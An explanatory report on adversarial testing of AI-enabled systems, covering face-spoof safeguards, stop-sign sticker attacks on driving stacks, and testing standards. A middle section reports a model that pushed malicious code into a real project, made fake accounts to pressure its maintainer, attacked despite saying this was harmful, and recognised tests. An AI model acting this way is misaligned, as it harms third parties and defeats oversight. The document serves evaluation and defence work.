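At each stage, the testers replay the attacks that worked at the previous stage, then redesign them to get past the new part. They should also replay some attacks that failed earlier, because a new part can create a weakness. The table tracks 1,000 pairs, each made up of a stranger and an employee.

| What the testers attack | Earlier attacks that still work | Pairs with a working attack after redesign |
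|---|---|---|
| Model alone | – | 200 |
| With pre-processing | 60 | 140 |
| With decision logic | 90 | 120 |
| With safeguards | 4 | 35 |

At the last stage, a team that only replayed its recordings would report 4 successes in 1,000, while a team that redesigned them would report 35. The other 85 pairs from the previous stage should stay on the list of known failures, because only the safeguards are stopping those attacks, and some may work again if the company changes its liveness-check supplier.

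### Safeguards that fail together

Testing the liveness check and the matcher separately does not show how many spoofed faces would pass both. Suppose 5 per cent of spoofed faces pass the liveness check and 10 per cent pass the matcher. If the two fail independently, 0.5 per cent (0.05 × 0.10) pass both, and the door opens to 5 spoofs in 1,000 attempts. If every spoof that passes the liveness check also passes the matcher, 5 per cent pass both, and the door opens to 50.

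The rate that matters is how often the matcher accepts the spoofs that have already passed the liveness check:

P(both) = P(passes liveness) × P(passes matcher, given that it passed liveness)

There is good reason to expect this second factor to be above 10 per cent, because a sharp, lifelike spoof is harder for both parts to reject. Suppose nine in ten spoofs are crude printouts, of which 1 per cent pass the liveness check and 4 per cent pass the matcher. The rest are good masks, of which 41 per cent pass the liveness check and 64 per cent pass the matcher. The overall rates are again 5 and 10 per cent. Even if the two parts fail independently within each type, the share that passes both is

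0.9 × 0.01 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.41 × 0.64 ≈ 0.027

This is more than five times the simple estimate, and an intruder with a good mask gets in 26 per cent of the time.

Testers can measure the overlap by running the liveness check and the matcher on the same spoofs and recording both results. They may have to change the door control to do this, because a system that stops when the liveness check rejects a spoof never records the matcher's result. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.5 per cent of spoofs pass both takes about 600 independent attempts without a success. Multiplying the two components' separate results assumes the independence that the testers need to check, although it seems to require much less testing.

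An attacker who designs a spoof for both parts can raise both percentages. The 5 and 10 per cent came from spoofs made without knowledge of the parts, and an optimised mask might pass the liveness check 30 per cent of the time and the matcher 60 per cent. The second safeguard helps most when fooling one part makes it harder to fool the other, for example if the material that looks most like living skin also blurs the features the matcher needs. A company choosing between two liveness checks should therefore probably prefer the one that is harder to fool together with its matcher, even if the other scores slightly better alone.

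### A hidden stop sign and a car that stops anyway

Research on self-driving cars shows how far the two kinds of result can differ. Several teams had designed stickers that stop an object detector from finding a stop sign, and measured success by the share of video frames in which the detector missed it. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked whether a car would then drive past the sign without stopping.

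They printed full-size signs with the stickers, filmed them from the roadway from 45 to 4 metres away, and ran the videos through four detectors. They then entered the detection rates for each distance into a driving simulator. The simulated car also had a tracker, which keeps a record of objects between frames, and route planning, steering and brakes. They ran each attack ten times at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 miles per hour.

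| Attack and detector | Frames in which the detector missed the sign | Runs in which the car crossed the stop line |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ on YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| SIB on YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB on Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

Much of this is due to the tracker, which deletes an object only after the detector has missed it in a set number of consecutive frames (40 in one tested setting). If the detector misses the sign in 60 per cent of frames, with each miss independent of the others, the chance of missing it throughout a given run of 40 frames is 0.6⁴⁰, or about one in 750 million. At a miss rate of 98 per cent, the chance is 45 per cent.

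The attacks worked best at long distances, where the car still has time to detect the sign as it gets closer. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and at 15 to 20 metres YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90.4 per cent of frames under the SIB attack. Some of the attacks' apparent success came from the detector's own limits. YOLO v2 never detected an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, so even without a sticker it missed the sign in about 66 per cent of frames, averaged over all distances.

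Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the whole car. They concentrated on the distances between the point where the detector first detects the sign and the point where it is too late to brake. They also corrected how often each apparent size of the sign was used to optimise the attack. At constant speed, a car spends many more frames far from the sign than close to it, and the share of frames at an apparent size s is proportional to 1/s². Earlier attacks had been optimised on all sizes equally.

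With both changes, the car crossed the line in about 70 per cent of runs on average, and in every run for some combinations of attack and speed. Correcting the sizes alone raised the overall miss rate for RP₂ only from 71.2 to 74.2 per cent, but it raised the violation rate at 25 miles per hour from 0 to 90 per cent. The overall miss rate is an average over all distances, so it barely reflected the larger rise at the critical distances, from 33.1 to 54.7 per cent.

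Attacks on a model can cause harm in the full system without being redesigned for it. In the same study, an existing T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians caused collisions in about 47 per cent of runs, and the redesigned version caused them in 82 per cent. The zero violation rates for stop signs also do not hold for every car. One of the original attacks caused violations in half of the runs when the tracker dropped an object after five missed frames and the car braked more gently.

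The zeros are also uncertain, because ten clean runs at one speed are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26 per cent. The simulator dropped detections at random, but on a real road, glare or an awkward angle may hide the sign for many frames in a row, which is what makes a tracker lose it.

### A language model questioned and at work

For a language model, the surrounding parts include its tools, its filters and the record of its past actions. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave models a capture-the-flag exercise, in which they had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's Mythos 5 instead tried to put malicious code into a stranger's real software project, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned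 actions in 9 of 43 runs. Internet access was on, and the safeguards Anthropic deploys with its general-release models were off.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools. They stopped the record just before the model submitted the malicious code and replaced the record with a summary, as such systems do when a record gets too long. They then added up to 16 statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Starting from the same summary, they either asked the model about the situation or let it continue its task.

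With all 16 statements in place, Mythos 5 generally answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that an attack would cause real harm.

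The size of this gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models. "Attack" here also includes preparing an attack. Still, the result is strong evidence against testing an agent by interviewing it. To find out whether its building assistant would reveal who entered the server room, the company should give the assistant a log and some tools, have a visitor ask persistently, and watch what the assistant does.

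The researchers switched off the filters against cyberattacks for all models to see the full range of behaviour. Their figures therefore describe models with tools but without a safeguard that a deployed product may have, and they don't measure how often an attack would get past that safeguard.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises to find out whether the incident was a one-off, and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

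| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
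| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles, so it might attack in surroundings that make attacking easier. The test's limits can also lower a rate. In 153 of 200 runs, Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text before it had used all its turns.

Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they suspected much more often that they were in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. Mythos 5's written reasoning raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse in actual use, so Järviniemi and colleagues are not confident that better alignment explains the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree on whether training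 or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

A test could instead overstate the danger if the model concludes that the people and services around it are simulated, because it may then do things that it would not do to real ones. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise against discarding bad behaviour whenever the model says that nothing is real, because models also say so when it is false. In the original incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated. In the replay, some of its reasons for saying so were plainly invalid, such as the clock showing the year 2026. OpenAI has found such statements in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic from real use. Bad behaviour in a simulation is therefore worth taking seriously, and good behaviour deserves less trust if the model suspected a test.

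The effect on a test result can be large. Suppose the building assistant reveals no names in 300 test conversations, but its reasoning mentions a possible test in 240 of them. Only the other 60 are reasonable evidence about ordinary use, and they support an upper limit on the disclosure rate of about 5 per cent instead of 1. Even 5 per cent may be too low, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it identified the exercise as a test of alignment 45 per cent of the time, although the question may have prompted some of those answers.

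Making the test more realistic is the obvious remedy, but it can make the test more dangerous. The July exercise was realistic partly because the model had a real internet connection and attacked real people. A closed test environment is safer but hard to disguise. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an agent that the Institute placed in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, in April 2026. Despite countermeasures, the agent worked out the organisation's name and a human operator's identity. A company can instead build its tests from recordings of real use, with the names replaced, and check whether the assistant behaves the same way in the tests as in real use.

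Testing a face matcher in a different environment from the one where it will be used can give misleading results. A laboratory has steady light and a clean lens, and guards who know the date of a test are likely to watch the door more closely that day. At least some test attempts should take place at the real door, without notice to the guards but with the approval of whoever is responsible for the building.

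### Recommendations for testing the whole

The US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) treats integration as a separate subject, with different testing frameworks for models, systems integration, how people work with systems, and operational use. The department's guidebook for test teams also calls for tests of emergent behaviour, which appears only when parts work together, and of calibrated trust, which means that people rely on a system about as much as it deserves. Someone who always accepts the system's output provides no second check on it.

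The method from Sandia National Laboratories gives more detail on how to proceed. Smith and colleagues adapt the eight steps of a red-team exercise, in which a team plays the attacker:

1. Define the goal, the scope and the threat model.
2. Assemble a team that includes experts in machine learning and in attacks on it.
3. Gather documents and interview the developers.
4. Find the points where someone could influence the ML component.
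5. Identify weaknesses and plan the tests.
6. Carry out the attacks and record their effects on the model and on later parts of the system.
7. Work out what those effects mean for the system's purpose.
8. Report the findings and possible remedies.

The fifth and sixth steps cover attacks on the model, the infrastructure around it, and its ordinary performance. Infrastructure is easy to neglect. An intruder who can edit the door's configuration file could lower the threshold from 0.80 to 0.10, which would let in almost anyone, even without patterned glasses. Replacing the whole parameter file would also work. Testers should also check that the model performs as well in the full system as it does alone. Smith and colleagues list a difference between the two among the signs of high risk.

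For the seventh step, Smith (2023), in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Artificial Intelligence Components*, proposes a table that traces each weakness from the model to the system and then to the application. In the door example, one row might start with printed spectacle frames that cause a false match. The false match opens the lock if the liveness check also passes, and the company then loses equipment. The people responsible for the system rate the severity of each consequence, so the matcher's developers don't have to estimate the cost of a stolen server.

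Smith and colleagues also rate the importance of what testers need for each part of the assessment. They rate the surrounding components and the operating environment as critical for judging the whole system, but of low importance for testing attacks on the model. The stop-sign experiments suggest that the second rating is too low, because the most damaging attacks came from people who had studied the tracker and the brakes.

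The paper sets out considerations but reports no trial of the method, so it is unclear how many additional weaknesses the method would help a team find. Even so, it has a useful rule that the final report must state what the team could not assess for lack of access or resources, and what risk that leaves. A company that bought its matcher without the training photographs would have a lot to report here, because the method rates training data as critical for testing both the model's performance and its resistance to attack.

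## What do standards and defence rules require of component tests?

This section compares seven documents from standards bodies, the European Union and the US military that cover the testing of ML components. They differ in who must follow them and in how much they require of a single component. None sets a numerical limit like the FIDO Alliance's limits for spoofed faces.

Three of the documents come from standards bodies. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025) combines requirements with guidance on testing AI systems. ETSI published *Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066) in 2024 and the European standard EN 304 223, on baseline cybersecurity for AI models and systems, in December 2025. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

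Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

The US military issued the other three. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, which examines whether a system works for its real users under realistic conditions. The department's February 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing, which looks for problems while a system is being built. The Department of Defense became the Department of War in September 2025, and its Manual 5000.103, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), deals with attacks through computers and networks. Jordan and Sparrow (2025) explain in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* that the department's manuals state what it requires, while its guidebooks supply the detail.

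| Document | Who must follow it | Tests of a component | Evidence | Numerical pass limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Nobody, unless a contract or law says so | Special tests for data quality and for models | Test records in a standard format | None among its listed contents |
| ETSI TR 104 066 | Nobody; it is a technical report | Methods for attacking and measuring a model | None prescribed | None; the tester sets a goal first |
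| ETSI EN 304 223 | Nobody, unless a contract or law says so | A security test before release | A security assessment | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Protection against poisoning, evasion and leaks, where appropriate | Declared accuracy and signed test reports | None; an "appropriate level" |
| Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 | The US military | Optional for the model alone, compulsory once integrated | Results on data the developer has never seen | None; each programme sets its own |
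| Department of Defense guidebook | Nobody | Advice on testing data sets, models and systems | Advice only | None that binds anyone |
| Department of War Manual 5000.103 | The US military | Planned tests from subcomponent to system | An approved plan and a detailed report | None; each programme sets its own |

### The voluntary standards

The final draft of ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 includes tests for data quality and for models, special coverage measures, and a worked example of a risk assessment. Testers can record their results in the templates from the general 29119 series and can review documents under ISO/IEC 20246.

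A buyer can therefore expect test reports from different suppliers to look alike, but the tested components may differ greatly in security. Two suppliers can follow the same process while one accepts ten times as many successful attacks as the other.

Some of the companion parts matter more for security but are less far along. Part 3 covers verification and validation, including formal methods (mathematical proofs) and simulation. It also covers how AI components interact with the ordinary software around them. The first draft went back to the committee in October 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). A second draft reached the formal approval stage on 6 February 2026, and the 2026 text in the American standards catalogue (ISO/IEC, 2026) is still a draft.

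The published part covers how testers should organise their work. Part 7, which will give guidance on red teaming, is at an early stage. The project was registered in April 2025, and the German standards body DIN lists it only as an approved work item on its project page, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*. According to ISO/IEC, the planned scope includes choosing objectives and attack vectors and running the exercise in line with the 29119 processes. Part 8 is meant to cover systems that generate text from prompts.

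ETSI's TR 104 066 is more useful to someone preparing to attack a matcher, because it describes actual methods. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements, and it covers components but not their integration. A team could follow it carefully for both the matcher and the liveness check and still not discover that a stranger can get in by holding up a small photo of an employee.

EN 304 223 requires testing but gives little detail on how to do it. Developers must test models and systems as part of a security assessment before release, and operators must test systems before deployment, with the developers' support. The standard recommends, but does not require, independent testers with relevant skills. It also recommends checking whether a model's outputs would let somebody reconstruct the model or its training data. It doesn't specify how many queries this check should use or how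 much leakage is acceptable, so a supplier could meet the recommendation with a brief test.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. Providers, the companies that put a system on the market, must declare in the instructions for use how accurate it is and which metrics were used. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. These include most of the attacks covered in earlier sections.

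Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. These are in effect acceptance criteria, and the provider chooses them. The technical documentation must include the test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and certain kinds of biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

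The main reason for the delay was that the supporting standards weren't ready. Once the EU has cited a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirement it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver these standards by April 2025 but missed the deadline. Their drafts include prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness and prEN 18282 on cybersecurity. EN 304 223 comes from a different body and is not part of this set. Without a cited standard, a provider has to argue from first principles that its level of robustness is "appropriate", and neither the provider nor a regulator who disagrees has an agreed figure to refer to.

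The server-room door is probably outside Article 15, so the AI Act may never set a security requirement for it. Annex III covers *remote* biometric identification, which the Act defines as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. Staff who stop in front of a camera to be let in are actively involved, and the Act's recitals exclude checks made only to give someone secure access to premises. This reading could be disputed, because the matcher compares each face with everyone on the staff instead of confirming one claimed identity.

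### Manual 5000.101: the model inside the system

Manual 5000.101 took effect on 9 December 2024 and binds all parts of the department. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. The manual would cover the door's matcher if it guarded a military building, but not the assistant that answers employees' questions.

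The manual makes it optional to test the model and its learning algorithm as a standalone component: testing of the AI model "may include" such tests, with security tracked "in the presence of adversarial attacks". Testing of the model integrated with the rest of the system "must include" its interaction with other components and with people, the consequences of errors and vulnerabilities, and any emergent behaviour. Testers must also consider the effects of compressing or converting a model to run on different hardware, which is sensible because researchers have built networks whose behaviour depends on the hardware.

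The stop-sign experiments are good evidence for this emphasis on the whole system, because the detector's miss rate was a poor predictor of whether the car would stop. However, a programme could satisfy the manual without ever attacking the model on its own, in which case its testers would not learn which part of the system stopped an attack.

The Department of Defense makes adversarial testing compulsory in live fire testing, which examines whether a system survives realistic attacks and, for weapons, how effective it is against targets. Testers must "include counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction" and consider the larger attack surface that the data, the model and the sensors create.

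The glossary's definitions of some of these terms don't clearly describe attacks. It defines extraction as retrieving information or features from data with the help of AI, which is an ordinary use of AI rather than an attack such as copying a model through queries. It defines interrogation as questioning an AI system to obtain information, which could cover membership inference or model copying but doesn't mention either. This looks like a drafting mistake, but a contractor who wanted to avoid an expensive extraction test could still cite the glossary, so a test plan should include its own definition of each attack.

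The manual is strongest on data. Besides the usual training and validation data, it distinguishes two kinds of test data. Developers and testers both receive the ordinary test data, so that they measure the finished model in the same way. The independent test data share no examples with the other sets, and the developers never see them.

The independent set has to represent real operations and include examples unlike anything in training. For the door, it might consist of pictures the building's camera took on winter evenings of people the supplier has never photographed. Withholding the set prevents the supplier from tuning the matcher to the test.

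Programme managers must also secure testers' access to training data and technical specifications, and test organisations help write contracts that provide the trained parameters and the settings used in training. A company that bought a matcher as only a file of parameters would lack the rest of this material. The department also wants model cards and data cards, which are short documents that record what a model can do, how it performed, and where its data came from.

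Operational testers must define when testing is adequate. The manual's example measures are how much the test data differ from the training data and how well the test data reflect the combinations of conditions found in operation. The second is probably the safer guide, because testing on the most surprising inputs gave such poor estimates of a model's accuracy.

### Manual 5000.103: AI as part of the attack surface

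Manual 5000.103 took effect on 25 February 2026 and applies to every system in the department, including prototypes. Test plans must cover the subcomponent, component, subsystem and system levels, with priorities based on the risk to the military mission. The testers must be independent of the developers and must assess what happens when an attacker exploits several weaknesses at once.

The manual covers AI only briefly. One table row tells planners to "consider training and model parameter data poisoning", altered analytics "and other attacks", and model extraction. Evasion, which has the most developed test methods, falls under "other attacks". The row also covers natural language processing, and the manual has no exception for generative AI, so it applies to language-model components that Manual 5000.101 leaves out.

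"Consider" makes for a weak requirement, because a planner who writes a paragraph about model extraction and decides against testing has arguably complied. Under the supply-chain row of the same table, planners are to "evaluate" software and hardware to determine where they came from.

The general rules partly make up for this. A test team that knows a component will fail may not leave it out or change the plan for that reason. The team must record every deviation from the plan and the reason for it. Reports must give the exact versions and configurations tested, the techniques used and the evidence that an attack succeeded. New software releases and newly discovered attacks call for a fresh assessment, so a retrained matcher's old result could not remain valid indefinitely.

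More detailed instructions for AI were planned. *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025), a briefing on the department's separate guidebook for cyber testing, listed an online Appendix M on AI-enabled systems, scheduled for August 2025. The appendix does not appear to be publicly available, and the AI row in the 2026 manual does not refer to it.

The February 2025 guidebook fills some of the gap. It recommends involving testers early, making sure requirements are testable, and using formal methods alongside physical tests. The Department of Defense calls it the current consensus and plans to add generative AI in a later edition. In the department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the office responsible for the guidebook acknowledges that formally approved policy on developmental testing of AI "is not yet available" and refers readers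 to the guidebook in the meantime. Because the guidebook is advisory, contractors can decline to follow it, so a programme that wants its methods has to write them into the contract.

### What became of the 2023 recommendations

Some of these ideas predate the manuals. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), from the National Academies' study of AI testing for the US Air Force, made testers responsible for finding attacks and environments that degrade a model's performance. It also proposed that testers make a model fail through a simulated backdoor attack and check whether the system's monitor detects the failure. For broad protection against attackers, the National Academies expected the Air Force to rely on ordinary cyber defences that deny access to data and queries.

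The department has since adopted rules on most of these points. Live fire tests must include poisoning, and Manual 5000.103 requires tests of the defences that keep attackers out. Test organisations must also support monitoring of systems in service, for instance with automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version. These rules apply to the whole department, not only the Air Force, and the overlap doesn't prove that the study led to any of them.

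Manual 5000.101 does not require the backdoor exercise itself, and it treats poisoning and monitoring separately. This is a pity because the exercise avoids the hardest part of backdoor testing. A company could train a copy of its matcher to accept anyone with a yellow sticker, install the copy on a test door, and send in a stranger. The testers already know the trigger, so they only have to check whether a person or system raises an alarm. The exercise would test whether the company would detect the use of a backdoor before a theft, though not whether the real matcher has one.

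### Should each project set its own limit?

Defenders of rules without numbers usually argue that risks differ, so a single limit would be too strict for a holiday album or too lax for a server room. Attacks differ too. A minimum of 70 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255 would be just within reach of the best models on CIFAR-10 and far beyond the best on CIFAR-100, and it would be almost irrelevant to whether an intruder could fool a system with a rubber mask. Any such number would also become outdated as attacks improve.

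Critics reply that developers who set their own pass criterion can always choose one they will meet. Developers also choose how many attacks to run and how strong to make them. For example, two suppliers might each promise that fewer than 5 per cent of attacks succeed. If one tries 20 attacks and the other 300, and neither sees a success, the first has shown with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 14 per cent, while the second has shown that it is below 1 per cent. Both could announce that they met their criterion. The first supplier's result would mean even less if it had also chosen weak attacks.

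How much this matters depends on who chooses, which in US defence is largely the buyer. A working group checks that each security requirement is measurable and testable, independent teams run the tests, and the government can return a product with exploitable weaknesses for repair. The programme office has reasons to want a pass, such as keeping to its schedule, but it also has to deal with any problems in the system afterwards.

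Under the AI Act, the provider defines the thresholds and, for most Annex III uses, also assesses its own compliance. Biometric systems are an exception, since an outside body must assess them if the provider has not applied harmonised standards. The complaint is therefore much stronger against the European arrangement than against the American one, at least until those standards exist.

The FIDO Alliance could set common limits because it covered only one task, with a fixed list of attacks and a fixed number of attempts. Similar limits are probably feasible for other narrow tasks that many products share, such as reading number plates. They are not feasible for a general-purpose assistant, for much the same reasons that a classifier is hard to certify under the Common Criteria.

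Rules could still remove much of developers' discretion without setting the limit themselves. They could require a stated confidence for every claimed rate. The supplier with 20 attacks would then need at least 59 clean trials to support its claimed rate of 5 per cent. They could also require whoever bears the loss to fix the limit before testing, somebody other than the developer to select the attacks, and the report to include the attacks that worked. Manual 5000.101's rule on withheld data and Manual 5000.103's ban on dropping tests that a component is expected to fail are existing rules of this kind.

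Until such rules apply to ordinary buyers, the company with the door has to put them in its purchase contract. It should do so before signing, while the supplier still has a reason to agree.
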